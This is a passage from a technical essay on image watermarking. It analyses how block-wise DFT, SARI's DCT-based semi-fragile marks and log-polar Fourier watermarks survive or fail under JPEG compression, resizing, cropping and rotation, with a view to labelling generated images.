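A rough calculation can stand in for the missing compression test. The figures below are only illustrative and assume that JPEG error is independent Gaussian noise, with each pixel's error drawn separately from a bell-shaped distribution. At a PSNR of 35 decibels, this noise has a standard deviation of about 4.5 grey levels, somewhat more than the 3.4-level change the watermark makes.

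The noise level of 35 decibels is realistic, as it corresponds to JPEG compression slightly stronger than quality 80. *CAS-CNN* (2016), a paper on removing compression artefacts, gives an average PSNR of 36.88 decibels for plain JPEG at quality 80 on the LIVE1 test images.

Because the DFT preserves energy, each coefficient receives noise of the same strength as the pixels. The digit in the first position changes with every unit, so an error of 4 or 5 turns it into a coin toss. The fifth digit changes only every 16 units, so the error it tolerates depends on where in that stretch the coefficient lies. If all starting values are equally likely, the error rate for position k is

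½ − (4/π²) · Σ e^(−2π²m²σ²/4ᵏ)/m², summed over m = 1, 3, 5 and so on,

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The table sets the results beside measurements by Yin, Ke and colleagues (2021), who counted the pixel bits that JPEG compression changed in eight greyscale photographs for *On the Robustness of "Robust reversible data hiding scheme"*.

| Bit position | Worth | Calculated error rate in coefficients at 35 dB | Measured share of pixel bits changed at quality 95 |
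|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50.0% | 49.7% |
| 2 | 2 | 50.0% | 46.3% |
| 3 | 4 | 49.9% | 31.3% |
| 4 | 8 | 41.7% | 16.0% |
| 5 | 16 | 22.6% | 8.0% |

The three lowest positions retain almost nothing, and the fourth retains very little. At 36.88 decibels, the average for quality 80, the formula still gives 36% for the fourth position and 18% for the fifth.

The measured rates are lower because quality 95 compresses images much less than platforms do. They come from pixels rather than Fourier coefficients, but they can still be used to check the formula. With noise of 1.6 grey levels, the formula gives 50, 48, 32, 16 and 8%, close to the five measured values. The noise model therefore seems adequate for average error rates, at least at mild compression.

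At these rates, the digest will almost certainly contain errors. Even if all 128 of its bits were in the fifth position, the probability that every one arrived intact would be 0.774¹²⁸, or roughly 10⁻¹⁴. The hidden message must also arrive intact, because a single wrong bit makes the digests differ. An error rate of one bit in 100,000 would leave about six wrong bits in the picture of the Earth.

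### Halving the image

Resizing damages the watermark more thoroughly. The simplest way to halve an image's width and height is to replace each 2 × 2 block with its average. If these blocks line up with the watermark's, the marked block 16, 32, 18, 22 becomes a single pixel with the value 22, which is half of the first coefficient, 44. The other three coefficients, which held all the message bits, cancel out of the average.

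A reader that divides the smaller image into new 2 × 2 blocks measures the differences between the averages of four old blocks. Enlarging the image first doesn't help either. Copying each pixel into a 2 × 2 square, for example, makes all three message-bearing coefficients zero, so the reader gets a string of zeros.

More elaborate resizing programs also use pixels outside the block, so they may preserve traces of the other coefficients. They still couldn't preserve the full message, because a 256 × 256 greyscale image at one byte per pixel takes up only 65,536 bytes before compression, less than the 73,728 bytes hidden in the original. Platforms also usually shrink images by factors other than two, which misaligns the block grids.

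Bits in the first coefficient would be more likely to survive. Mandal and Ghosal put one bit there in each green block and two in each red or blue block, starting at the second-lowest digit. Averaging halves the coefficient, which moves these bits down to the lowest digits of the new pixel. They survive if the program rounds halves down, though the next JPEG compression will probably destroy them.

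*Where is the Watermark?* (2025) uses the low frequencies more deliberately. It also embeds block by block to locate changes, but it uses a wavelet transform, which separates an image into a smaller, smoother copy and several layers of detail. The embedder changes only the smooth copy because low frequencies are likely to withstand common image processing better. Ghoshal and Mandal, by contrast, use the first coefficient only for readjustment.

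### Repeating a short identifier

A 64-bit identifier would be enough to name a generator, so the embedder could use the rest of the 73,728 bytes to repeat it. This repetition is the most promising repair that keeps the 2 × 2 blocks and the digit replacement.

None of the three platforms in Ghorbanpour and colleagues' test would resize a greyscale image of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. Such an image contains 262,144 blocks with three usable coefficients each. Storing one bit in the fourth position of every coefficient gives 786,432 bits, enough for 12,288 copies of the identifier. The watermark reader takes a majority vote among the copies of each bit.

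At an error rate of 41.7%, about 7,160 of the 12,288 copies would be right and 5,130 wrong. These counts would typically vary by only about 55, so the majority would practically never be wrong. Around 460 copies would be enough to recover all 64 bits in 99 out of 100 images. Bits in the third position would need more than six million copies because their error rate is so close to 50%.

Under this noise model, repetition turns a fragile method into a fairly robust one. But the vote works only if the errors in different copies are largely independent, and JPEG errors aren't. Shu and Wu (2016), in *Quality Adaptive Low-Rank Based JPEG Decoding with Applications*, explain that compression noise depends on the image and that blocks with similar fine detail tend to have similar errors. JPEG also rounds many small high-frequency coefficients to zero, whatever they contained.

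The last effect is especially harmful here because the scheme hides its bits in differences between adjacent pixels. In an evenly grey area, a 1 in the fourth position makes the pixels of its block 4 levels lighter or darker than the average. If half the bits are 1, the whole pattern contributes about 5 to a typical coefficient in JPEG's 8 × 8 blocks. Yin and colleagues print a table for quality 70 in which 43 of the 64 quantisation steps are 20 or larger. JPEG rounds a coefficient to zero if it is smaller than half its step, so most of the pattern vanishes.

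The reader would then find a 0 in nearly every copy from such an area. These copies would be wrong wherever the identifier contains a 1, and adding more of them would only increase the majority for 0. Most unmarked photographs would also produce mostly 0s, because their neighbouring pixels seldom differ enough to put a 1 in the fourth position. The reader might therefore be unable to tell a damaged label from no label.

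An embedder could concentrate on textured areas, where larger coefficients survive compression, or use the fifth position and accept more visible changes. It is hard to say how much either would help without a test on real JPEG files. A more direct approach is to choose coefficients and steps that match JPEG's quantisation, as the SARI watermark does.

The scheme treats the red, green and blue channels of a colour image as three separate images, which triples the number of message-bearing coefficients, but JPEG compression can reduce this gain. JPEG encoders often merge colour values in 2 × 2 squares. If these squares line up with the watermark's blocks, only the luminance keeps the differences within a block. After decoding, the block's red, green and blue coefficients are then nearly the same, except for the first one, so they no longer carry three independent sets of bits.

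Repetition doesn't help against the halving described above, because all 12,288 copies are in the coefficients that averaging removes. Cropping is less of a problem because a 2 × 2 grid has only four possible positions, and a reader could try each of them. However, the reader would also have to work out where in the identifier the remaining part begins.

### Other fragile transforms

Kieu and Chang (2009) also apply the DFT block by block. They hide a greyscale watermark image in a greyscale picture and report that their method detects and exactly locates any tampered region. Ghoshal and Mandal's check shows only whether an image has been tampered with, not where. Someone who already knew Ghoshal and Mandal's hidden picture could locate damaged blocks from wrong pixels in the extracted copy, but their algorithm compares only the digests.

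Dimitrov, Cintra and colleagues (2015) propose a more fragile watermark in *Fragile Watermarking Using Finite Field Trigonometrical Transforms*. They replace ordinary arithmetic with arithmetic modulo a prime number p, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. All results are whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, so no rounding is needed.

The embedder splits each pixel into a multiple of p and a remainder, transforms the remainders block by block, adds the watermark to the coefficients and reverses the transform. With p = 7, the block 15, 36, 17, 20 has the remainders 1, 1, 3 and 6. For a 2 × 2 block, the cosine transform uses the same sums and differences as the DFT, multiplied by constants and reduced modulo 7. Applied to these remainders, it gives 2, 4, 0 and 6.

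Changing the first pixel from 15 to 16 changes all four results, to 6, 5, 1 and 1, so every value of the watermark recovered from that block will be wrong. In the ordinary DFT, the same edit moves each coefficient by half a unit, which rounding might remove. In modular arithmetic, a small change in a pixel doesn't produce a correspondingly small change in the coefficients.

In one test, Dimitrov and colleagues raised about one pixel in a hundred by a single grey level, and a watermark in 2 × 2 blocks clearly showed where the changes were. In another, changing one pixel by one level distorted a whole 32 × 32 block of the recovered watermark. Larger blocks therefore locate an edit less precisely, although they are just as sensitive to it.

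JPEG compression would break such a mark. In Yin and colleagues' test, compression at quality 95 changed the lowest bit of about half the pixels. If those changes were independent, at most one 2 × 2 block in 16 would be unchanged, and the detector would report tampering almost everywhere.

The method also has a practical drawback because the reader needs the original image to recover the watermark. Lin and Delp consider a fragile mark effective only if it works without the original, which may no longer exist or which the owner may not want to share. A verifier who has both the original and the watermark could also recreate the marked image and compare it with the received one pixel by pixel.

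Dimitrov and colleagues offer a second mode that partly avoids this. The owner publishes the marked image as a signature and leaves the picture unchanged. A recipient then checks the picture against the signature from a trusted source. Small primes keep the marking invisible, while larger ones such as p = 73 make it visible, but this mode can use larger primes because nobody has to look at the signature. However, the picture carries no mark, so this mode can't provide a label embedded in the pixels.

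### Where fragility is useful

Fragile marks suit collections whose files nobody is supposed to recompress. Lin and Delp mention image databases, courtroom evidence and press photographs from cameras that mark each picture as they take it. The organisation that marks the images in a medical database often also checks them. It can control how it stores the files, and a false alarm leads to an internal enquiry rather than a wrong public claim about where a picture came from.

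Some archives can't accept even an invisible change to the original. Ghoshal and Mandal's embedder overwrites digits without keeping a copy, so nobody can restore the exact original from the marked image. *Localized lossless authentication watermark (LAW)* (Celik, Sharma and colleagues, 2003) describes a mark that locates tampered regions and that a user can remove to recover the exact original. A hospital could use it to check a scan and then examine the unmodified data.

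If a scheme marks and checks each block independently, someone can also reassemble genuine marked blocks into a false image in which every block passes. Making the blocks depend on one another fixes this weakness.

One way to detect moved blocks is to store information about each block elsewhere in the image. *Image Fragile Watermarking Algorithm Based on Deneighborhood Mapping* (2022) also uses 2 × 2 blocks, but works directly on the pixels. Each block holds its own authentication bits, while another block, chosen by a fixed mapping, holds the bits for restoring it. The detector checks both blocks, so a moved block is likely not to match its new partner. *Image content dependent semi-fragile watermarking with localized tamper detection* (2021) computes bits from the content of some blocks and hides them in others chosen with a secret key, so a forger without the key doesn't know which blocks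 belong together.

Çelik, Sharma and Saber, in *Hierarchical watermarking for secure image authentication with localization*, use a hierarchy of blocks instead. Small blocks show where an edit occurred, and signatures at higher levels cover larger areas. Rearranging the small blocks changes the content of a larger one, so its signature no longer matches. This prevents the forgery and preserves the precise location of edits, which earlier schemes had often given up for security.

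However, links between distant blocks make cropping more damaging. The remaining blocks may lose bits that were stored in the removed part of the image, even though their own pixels haven't changed.

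## SARI, a cosine-transform watermark that tolerates JPEG

Ching-Yung Lin and Shih-Fu Chang built SARI (Self-Authentication-and-Recovery Images) at Columbia University to distinguish JPEG compression from tampering. The 2 × 2 scheme loses its hidden bits under JPEG compression because it ignores how JPEG rounds coefficients. SARI takes its rounding steps from a JPEG table, so its bits survive any single compression no harsher than that table. Columbia University's *SARI* project page lists medical, insurance, police and news images as intended uses, since people need to compress these files without altering their content. *SARI* (Lin and Chang, 2001) describes a prototype with a free marking program and a separate checker that could run online as a third-party service.

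SARI hides the information for checking an image in the image itself. Lin's earlier method put this information in an encrypted signature that travels with the image. For a greyscale image of 320 × 240 pixels, the signature was 767 bytes, about 1% of the uncompressed size. A platform could strip such a signature as easily as it strips C2PA metadata.

### Two rules about rounding

SARI uses the same 8 × 8 blocks as JPEG and relies on two properties of JPEG's rounding, called the order rule and the step rule here.

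The order rule compares coefficients at the same position in two blocks. If one is larger before compression, it can't be smaller afterwards, although the two may become equal. Lin gives an example with two blocks near the right eye of Lenna, a standard test portrait. With a step of 16, the coefficients 486 and 727 become 480 and 720, while −17 and −16 both become −16.

JPEG never reverses the order of the two coefficients. It divides both by the same step, giving a and b, with a the larger, then rounds these to whole numbers A and B. Each rounding moves a value by at most a half, so A − B is greater than −1 and, being a whole number, must be at least 0. Multiplying both by the step again keeps them in that order. The same argument applies to every later compression, whatever table it uses.

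But both blocks must use the same table in each compression. If one block had a step of 10 and the other a step of 16, the coefficients 17 and 18 would become 20 and 16, which reverses their order. Ordinary JPEG files meet this condition because the encoder uses one table for all blocks of a channel.

The step rule is Lin's result from the first section that the reader can recover a multiple of the watermark's step exactly if JPEG's step is no larger. JPEG moves a coefficient by at most half of JPEG's step. If that step is smaller than the watermark's, the coefficient ends up less than half a watermark step from where it started, so no other multiple is closer. If the steps are equal, the coefficient is already a multiple of JPEG's step and doesn't move.

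### How SARI hides and checks its bits

The bits to hide come from the order rule. A secret mapping pairs the blocks, and the embedder compares the coefficients of the two blocks in each pair at several positions, six in Lin's main example. At each position, it records a 1 if the first block's coefficient is at least as large as the second's, and a 0 otherwise.

The embedder uses the step rule to hide three of these bits in each block, setting coefficients to even multiples of a step for 0 and odd multiples for 1. It uses different coefficients for hiding than for comparing, so hiding the bits doesn't change the comparisons. Another secret mapping determines which block carries which bits.

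The designer chooses the lowest JPEG quality that the mark has to survive and takes the watermark's steps from the table for that quality. Lin mostly uses 50 and considers images below that quality too degraded to count as authentic.

At this floor, one of the bit-carrying coefficients in Lin's calculations has a step of 16. Suppose its value is 37 and it has to carry a 1. The embedder moves it to 48, the nearest odd multiple of 16. The table shows what a watermark reader gets after different compressions.

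| JPEG step | Value after JPEG | Nearest multiple of 16 | Bit read |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 3 × 16 | 1 |
| 11 | 44 | 3 × 16 | 1 |
| 30 | 60 | 4 × 16 | 0 |
| 11, then 13 | 39 | 2 × 16 | 0 |

A step of 30 corresponds to a quality of about 27, well below the floor, so the loss of the bit is expected. The loss in the last row is more troubling, because the bit would survive either compression alone, at steps of 11 and 13 (qualities of about 66 and 60). Lin's proof of the step rule covers only one compression, and the errors from several can add up.

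A bit always survives if the successive JPEG steps add up to less than the watermark's step. With a floor of 50, this covers any two compressions at quality 80 or above, but not every pair at around quality 70. Repeated compression matters for labels because people download images from one platform and post them on another.

To check an image, the authenticator reads the hidden bits and repeats the comparisons. It accepts coefficients that have become equal but reports a reversed order as tampering. A mismatch may come from either block of the pair or from the block that carries the bit, so the authenticator uses other comparisons involving these blocks to find the altered one. This works best when only a small area has been edited.

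SARI can also roughly repair altered areas. The embedder shrinks the image to half its width and height, compresses this copy heavily and hides the result in other coefficients. The data for each block of the small copy go into four blocks of the full image. If someone paints over a face, the authenticator can fill the area with a blurry version of the original.

### Image quality and false alarms

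For a JPEG quality floor of 50, Lin calculates an expected PSNR of 43.03 decibels with authentication bits alone and 32.75 decibels with full recovery bits added. The lower figure seems inconsistent with his formula, which gives about 36.8 decibels for the coefficients he lists. But when he tried full recovery bits on the Lenna test image, he measured 32.95 decibels and found the loss of quality noticeable. As a compromise, he suggests recovery bits that survive only down to quality 75.

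Lin puts the probability of a false alarm under acceptable JPEG compression at zero, because both rules hold exactly. To achieve this, the authenticator has to read the coefficients directly from the compressed file, since decoding to pixels would add rounding errors. The programs also have to use integer versions of the DCT and its inverse.

The embedder must check that the bits are still correct after it rounds the marked image to whole pixel values. In Lin's experiments, about 10% of blocks needed correcting, most of them no more than twice. He didn't prove that the corrections always succeed.

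Random noise has no fixed limit, so it can cause false alarms. Lin considers Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2 grey levels, which corresponds to a PSNR of 42 decibels. The probability that this noise causes a false alarm by corrupting the hidden bits is 0.17%. The probability that it reverses at least one comparison in a pair of blocks has a median of 12% for the Lenna image, because many of the compared coefficients are already nearly equal. If the authenticator ignores reversals smaller than the watermark's step, this median falls to about nine in a billion.

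### Lin's tests and two weaknesses

Lin tested the mark on a 256 × 256 greyscale version of Lenna. He used a variant in which each bit depends on two coefficients, so the embedder can choose the less visible change. The PSNR was 40.7 decibels with authentication bits alone and 37.0 decibels with the weaker recovery bits added.

The mark survived every compression at quality 50 or above in XV, an image viewer. In Photoshop it survived the medium, high and maximum settings, but the low setting caused false alarms because some of its quantization steps were larger than the watermark's. A designer supporting a particular program or platform therefore needs to know its actual quantization table. Lin also deleted a pin from Lenna's hat and saved the result at medium quality. The authenticator located the edit and restored an approximation of the pin.

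A broader benchmark covered nine images, including portraits, landscapes and an insurance document. Four viewers judged how strong the marks could be before they became visible. At those strengths, all nine marks survived Photoshop 5.0's quality settings from 4 to 10. The authenticator detected changes as small as a single pixel and every case of "crop and replacement" (pasting new content over part of an image). It also reported blurring as a change. Lin gives no results for trimmed or resized images.

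Lin estimates that a replaced area of 20 × 20 pixels has about a 10⁻⁴³ chance of escaping detection. This assumes that the edit changes the bits at random, which isn't true of all edits. In *New Semi-Fragile Image Authentication Watermarking Techniques Using Random Bias and Nonuniform Quantization*, Maeno, Sun, Chang and colleagues (2006) point out that an editor can delete an object by covering it with smooth background. The compared coefficients then become almost equal, so the authenticator ignores them because of the tolerance that prevents false alarms.

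Maeno and colleagues propose two remedies. One compares each difference with a secret random threshold instead of zero, and the other records the size of the difference in several bits. They developed both for JPEG 2000, a later standard that uses wavelets.

SARI is also vulnerable to forgery. *On the security of the SARI image authentication system* (Radhakrishnan and Memon, 2001) shows that an attacker who knows the check bits of a few images marked with the same secret key can get arbitrary images accepted. Lin's thesis describes a version that draws new mappings from a random seed, so different images needn't share them.

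### An origin identifier in SARI's coefficients

A label doesn't need to detect edits, so a generator could drop the comparisons and use the same coefficients to carry an identifier. The gap in the tolerance would then no longer matter. The hidden bits are also the part of SARI that resists noise better.

An image of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels has 16,384 blocks, so at three bits per block it can hold 768 copies of a 64-bit identifier. Facebook, X and Instagram recompress images of this size but don't otherwise alter them, and Facebook's lowest JPEG quality is above the minimum SARI tolerates. If Facebook's quantization steps are no larger than the watermark's, every copy should survive one upload almost without error.

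SARI also solves a problem that repetition couldn't solve in the 2 × 2 scheme, where JPEG turns many of the 1s in flat areas into 0s. In SARI, a coefficient with a step of 16 has to be at least 16 in size to carry a 1, so JPEG with a step of 16 or less can't round it to zero.

These changes may be visible in flat areas. For authentication bits, Lin suggests representing 1 by an even multiple, because flat areas mostly produce 1s and their coefficients are already close to zero. An identifier contains both 0s and 1s whatever the picture, so this would help only about half the time. The variant that spreads a bit over two coefficients would still work, because the embedder can pair a flat block with a textured one.

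Other kinds of processing would cause some errors. Gaussian noise at 35 decibels, the level used for the 2 × 2 scheme, would flip roughly 12% of the bits, or about 92 of the 768 copies, which is far too few to change a majority vote. SARI's coefficients therefore make a good label for an image that keeps its size and position.

### Cropping, resizing and the lost grid

Trimming one column of pixels from the left edge disrupts the mark. Each block the reader measures then contains seven columns of one original block and one column of the next. The pattern for the coefficient in the table above, which represents one and a half waves across the block, keeps only 21% of its former strength in the new measurement, falling from 48 to about 10. The rest of the measurement comes from other coefficients and the neighbouring block.

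Lin suggests shifting a cropped image until the blocks line up again. For resized images, his earlier signature method records the original size, and the authenticator restores it before checking. To read a label, a detector would need the original size from a source other than metadata, which platforms remove. If a generator produces only a few standard sizes, the detector could try each one, but this works only for uncropped images.

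Enlarging a shrunken image to its original size doesn't always recover the watermark's bits. Suppose a platform halves an image's width and height by averaging squares of four pixels, and the reader enlarges it again by copying each pixel. Even with the grid aligned, the coefficient falls to 69% of its value, from 48 to 33, which reads as 0. A reader that is given the scale could correct for this loss, but compressing the smaller image does further damage.

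Halving the image squeezes the same wave into half as many pixels, so JPEG treats it as finer detail. At quality 70, Lin's table gives a step of 31 for the new frequency and 10 for the original. The mark would therefore probably fail the practical test of halving followed by JPEG at quality 70, even if the reader knew exactly where every block had been. Slower waves would be a better choice for images that platforms shrink, since the slowest wave across a block keeps 96% of its strength under the same averaging and copying.

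A small test of a similar mark shows the same pattern. The open-source library *invisible-watermark* (Wang, 2023) combines wavelets with a block-wise DCT by default. In the test, a 64-bit message hidden with a frequency-domain method in an image about 1,920 pixels wide survived JPEG compression, noise and a change in brightness, but not cropping, a 50% reduction in size or a 30-degree rotation. The documentation doesn't state the JPEG quality, but these failures are to be expected from a mark tied to a grid. *InvisMark* (2024) cites Stable Diffusion as a commercial image generator that adopted wavelet or cosine marks, and describes such marks as vulnerable to relatively minor alterations.

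*What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* (2026) notes that recovery after such changes depends on synchronisation, not on the strength of the mark. To resynchronise SARI without the original image, a detector would have to find the scale, any rotation and the position of the grid, with the position accurate to well under a pixel. On an image 1,024 pixels wide, a scale error of 0.1% shifts the blocks at the far edge by about a pixel.

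A detector could search the possibilities, but every attempt adds a chance of a false positive. With the earlier rule of accepting 56 matching bits out of 64, a detector making a million independent attempts on each image would mistake about 3 in 10,000 unmarked images for marked ones.

A second watermark can reduce the search by showing how the image has moved. *Estimation of geometric transformation matrices using grid-shaped pilot signals* (2026) uses a hidden grid for this and describes cropping as unsolved by earlier methods. Fernandez, Souček and colleagues instead trained two neural networks in *Geometric Image Synchronization with Deep Watermarking* (2025). One adds a faint pattern to the image, and the other estimates where the corners of the received image lay in the original. Software can then reverse the crop, rotation or change of perspective before it reads the main watermark.

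On 512 × 512 pixel images, the estimated corners were off by an average of 7.3 pixels across all tests. This was accurate enough to help some neural watermarks considerably. In one cropping test, the share of correctly read bits rose from 53% to 92% for TrustMark, but only from 50% to 57% for MBRS.

For SARI, an error of 7.3 pixels is almost the width of a block, so the detector would still need a fine search. Fernandez and colleagues also say their method can't determine an image's original resolution. SARI needs that resolution, unlike many modern watermarks, which always work at a fixed size.

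### Later semi-fragile schemes

Later designs have mostly improved the detection of edits. *Image content dependent semi-fragile watermarking with localized tamper detection* moves the hidden bits from DCT to wavelet coefficients and derives them from the average brightness of each block. The embedder sorts these averages into 16 ranges and gives each range a four-bit code, chosen so that only one bit changes if compression pushes an average into the next range.

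The embedder stores each bit three times within a 4 × 4 block, which helps the detector judge how severe a change is. JPEG compression leaves weak errors scattered across the image, while an inserted object produces a cluster of strong errors. A classifier trained on such patterns labeled 7,200 test images as clean, compressed, edited, or both edited and compressed. It was right for 97.97% of them, although it wrongly reported an edit in 90 of the 1,800 images that had only been compressed. The compressed images had JPEG qualities from 75 to 95, and none of the four categories covers resizing or cropping.

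*Tamper-evident Image using JPEG Fixed Points* (2025) detects edits without a separate hidden message. A program repeatedly compresses and decompresses an image until doing so again with the same quantization table no longer changes it. Any later edit disturbs this state, and compressing the image once more reveals the affected blocks. But recompression with a different table also counts as tampering, so this method is less tolerant of JPEG than SARI and even less suitable for labels on social media.

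In their poster for the 2026 NDSS security conference, *Frequency-Domain Chaotic Watermarking for Image Authentication Against Deepfakes*, Das, Fatima and colleagues generate a noise-like pattern from a secret key and add it to mid-frequency DCT coefficients in each colour channel. They tested it on three collections of face images, with a PSNR of about 51 decibels and an extraction time of about 0.04 seconds per image.

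Das and colleagues say the mark survives deepfake manipulation and show examples of extracted patterns, but give no error rates. They also report no measurements for JPEG compression, resizing or cropping, and leave robustness analysis to a separate paper. A PSNR of 51 decibels means a typical change of 0.7 grey levels, well below the 4.5 levels of noise at 35 decibels. A detector would have to combine evidence from many coefficients to find such a faint pattern after compression.

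The proposal has a more basic limitation as a public label because the program needs the original image to extract the pattern. It subtracts the original's DCT from that of the received image. A company could do this for images in its own archive if it could first find the right original, but a newspaper couldn't do it for an unfamiliar picture.

Block-level marks can survive some crops. *Where is the Watermark?*, a wavelet scheme that embeds marks in low frequencies, reports that they survive cropping of up to half the image and still respond to changes in the content.

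## A whole-image Fourier watermark that survives rotation and scaling

Small geometric changes can make a watermark undetectable. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2001), in *Rotation, Scale, and Translation Resilient Watermarking for Images*, cite a measurement in which a rotation of 3.5 degrees or a 2% change of size cut the signal-to-noise ratio of a match between two images from 30 decibels to 3. A detector could search for the right alignment, but trying 1,024 × 1,024 positions, 360 angles and 100 sizes would take about 38 billion comparisons. A Fourier transform of the whole image removes most of this search, because shifting, rotating and scaling an image change its Fourier magnitudes in simple ways.

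### How Fourier magnitudes respond to a moved image

Moving an image a pixels to the right and b pixels down replaces f(x, y) with f(x − a, y − b). Every coefficient in the DFT then gains an extra factor:

F′(u, v) = e^(−2πi(ua/M + vb/N)) · F(u, v).

This factor has a magnitude of 1, so only the phase changes. The result is exact if the pixels pushed off one edge reappear at the opposite edge. In practice they usually disappear and other pixels take their place, which changes the magnitudes somewhat.

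Rotating an image rotates its Fourier magnitudes by the same angle. For a square image, the wave in the DFT formula depends on position and frequency only through the sum ux + vy, which stays the same if (x, y) and (u, v) rotate by the same angle. For example, a picket fence produces a strong horizontal wave, and turning the photograph by 30 degrees turns that wave by 30 degrees. A ring around the centre of the magnitudes looks the same after any rotation, and some designers later used this property to mark the starting noise of image generators.

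Enlarging an image stretches every wave. If the image doubles in size, a wave that repeated every 8 pixels repeats every 16, so its frequency halves. For an enlargement by a factor s, with frequencies measured in waves per pixel,

|F′(u, v)| = c · |F(su, sv)|,

where c is the same for all frequencies. The pattern of magnitudes contracts towards the centre as the picture grows.

A watermark reader can avoid this contraction by counting waves per image width instead of per pixel, if nobody has cropped the image. A wave that fits 60 times across an image 3,000 pixels wide still fits 60 times after Facebook has shrunk the image to 2,048 pixels. Lin and colleagues don't count this method as real robustness to scaling, because it fails when the watermark reader doesn't know how much of the image is missing. They were considering someone who prints a picture, crops it and scans it again.

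### Log-polar coordinates

The next step is to describe each frequency by its direction θ and the logarithm ρ of its distance from the centre:

u = e^ρ cos θ, v = e^ρ sin θ.

After a rotation by α and an enlargement by s, the magnitudes become

|F′(ρ, θ)| = c · |F(ρ + log s, θ − α)|.

Rotation adds the same amount to every angle. Scaling multiplies every distance by the same factor, and the logarithm turns this multiplication into an addition. For example, frequencies at distances of 10, 20 and 40 from the centre have base-2 logarithms of 3.3, 4.3 and 5.3. Doubling the image's size moves them to 5, 10 and 20, with logarithms of 2.3, 3.3 and 4.3, so the whole map shifts by 1 along the ρ axis.

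O'Ruanaidh and Pun (1998), in *Rotation, scale and translation invariant spread spectrum digital image watermarking*, applied this idea from pattern recognition to watermarks. The log-polar map turns rotation and scaling into shifts, and shifts don't change Fourier magnitudes, so they took a second Fourier transform, this time of the log-polar map. In theory, shifting, rotating or scaling the image leaves the magnitudes of this second transform unchanged, and an embedder can hide a message in them.

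The version designed to survive rotation and scaling was demonstrated on one picture, a 500 × 480 pixel image of a mandrill. The watermark reader recovered a 104-bit message after the picture was rotated by 143 degrees and reduced to 75% of its size. The message also survived JPEG compression at quality 75 and could be read from a piece about half the size of the original.

Embedding is the difficult step, because the embedder has to convert the log-polar map back into an image. The map samples the centre densely and the outer regions sparsely, so each conversion loses detail. O'Ruanaidh and Pun needed a map of at least 512 × 512 values to recover even a fairly poor image. Estimating values between samples also works badly when neighbouring magnitudes differ greatly, as they do in most images. O'Ruanaidh and Pun therefore suggested converting only the watermark and adding the result to the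 image's magnitudes.

Zheng, Zhao and El Saddik (2003) tried both versions in *RST Invariant Digital Image Watermarking Based on Log-Polar Mapping and Phase Correlation*. The first produced ripples in the image, and they called the image quality "definitely unacceptable". In the second, the conversion distorted the watermark, and they found it extremely hard to make the mark both invisible and robust.

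### A watermark made of directional sums

Lin and colleagues avoided the problem by giving up the reversible representation. Many different images can have the same short list of measurements, so the embedder only has to find one that looks like the original and yields a list close to the watermark. (The first author is the Ching-Yung Lin who built SARI.) Their detector works as follows:

1. It pads the image with black and computes the DFT. The padding gives more closely spaced frequencies, which makes the next step more accurate.
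2. It converts the magnitudes to log-polar coordinates and leaves out the lowest and highest frequencies. Changes to the lowest are easily visible, and compression often damages the highest.
3. For each direction, it adds up the logarithms of the magnitudes along the radius.
4. It adds the result for each direction to the result for the perpendicular direction, which leaves 90 values, one for each degree.
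5. It compares these values with the watermark at all 90 possible rotations and keeps the best match.

Scaling the image slides the Fourier magnitudes along the radius, so adding them up along the radius largely removes its effect, because the same magnitudes still contribute to the sum. Taking logarithms first keeps a few very strong low frequencies from dominating the sum. Combining perpendicular directions lets the embedder make changes in whichever direction hides them better. In a photograph of tall buildings, for example, one direction hides changes much better than the other.

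The measure of similarity is the correlation coefficient

D = (w · v) / √((w · w)(v · v)),

where w is the watermark, v is the list of extracted values and the dot means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding the results. D is 1 if the lists are proportional and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The detector reports a mark if the best D exceeds a threshold.

The DFT treats an image as if copies of it lay side by side, so the sharp jumps at the borders of a rectangular image produce strong horizontal and vertical waves. If someone rotates the image and crops it back to a rectangle, these waves stay horizontal and vertical while the rest of the pattern turns. Before the comparison, the detector therefore discards 16 values around the peak they cause and uses the other 74.

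It also applies a filter, based on 10,000 photographs, that cancels the tendency of neighbouring directions to have similar values. The formula for D doesn't remove the constant that the factor c adds to every sum of logarithms, but this filter should remove most of it.

### Embedding the sums

The embedder measures the original image in the same way and takes a weighted average of the result and the watermark. More weight on the watermark makes the mark stronger but more visible. The embedder then spreads the required change over all the magnitudes in each direction. If a direction contains 100 magnitudes and the sum of their logarithms has to rise by 2, each logarithm rises by 0.02, which makes each wave about 2% stronger. The phases don't change, and the inverse DFT gives the marked image.

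Translating these changes into DFT coefficients is only approximate. Each log-polar value is a weighted average of up to four DFT magnitudes, and one DFT magnitude can affect several log-polar values that need different changes. The embedder uses a weighted average of the conflicting changes and repeats the process, usually three or four times, until the detector can find the mark reliably. The errors affect only the small changes, whereas in O'Ruanaidh and Pun's first version they affected the picture itself.

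The embedder can't set all 74 values independently because neighbouring directions share DFT coefficients. The watermark therefore has 37 values, each used twice in a row.

### Tests on stock photographs

Lin and colleagues chose a strength that gave an average signal-to-noise ratio of about 40 decibels. This ratio compares the mark with the image's own pixel values, whereas PSNR uses the maximum of 255. If a typical pixel value is 130, 40 decibels means a typical change of 1.3 grey levels, or a PSNR of about 46 decibels. The mark changes each wave by a percentage, so it resembles the picture's own texture and is well hidden if that texture is uniform. But each wave runs across the whole picture, so the mark can become visible in an image that combines rough and smooth areas.

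To measure false positives, they looked for ten different watermarks in 10,000 unmarked images. Most of the best matches had a D between 0.2 and 0.4, because each was the highest of 90 attempts. The highest D was 0.55, so they had to use a statistical model to estimate the false positive rate for thresholds above that.

Zheng and colleagues suspected that the search over rotations makes false positives likely. Lin and colleagues included the search in their measurements, so a designer can compensate by raising the threshold. The search's real drawback is that the detector then misses more damaged marks. Zheng and colleagues also pointed out that the search ignores fractions of a degree. Using each watermark value twice should reduce this problem, since an error of half a degree is only a quarter of the width of a doubled value.

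Lin and colleagues marked 2,000 images for the robustness tests, although one test used only 947. They ran most of the geometric tests in two versions, one with a grey border around the picture so that no marked content was lost, and one with part of the marked picture cut off, as usually happens in practice.

| Change | Amounts tested | Detection without loss of marked content | Detection with cropping |
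|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 4, 8, 30 and 45 degrees | Very reliable at one false positive in 1,000, weaker at lower rates; the angle made little difference | Clearly worse, and dependent on the angle |
| Enlargement | 5, 10, 15 and 20% | Little affected at relatively high false positive rates, weaker at lower ones | Severely worse, especially for larger enlargements |
| Reduction | 5, 10, 15 and 20% | Almost unaffected at relatively high false positive rates, slightly weaker at lower ones | Not applicable |
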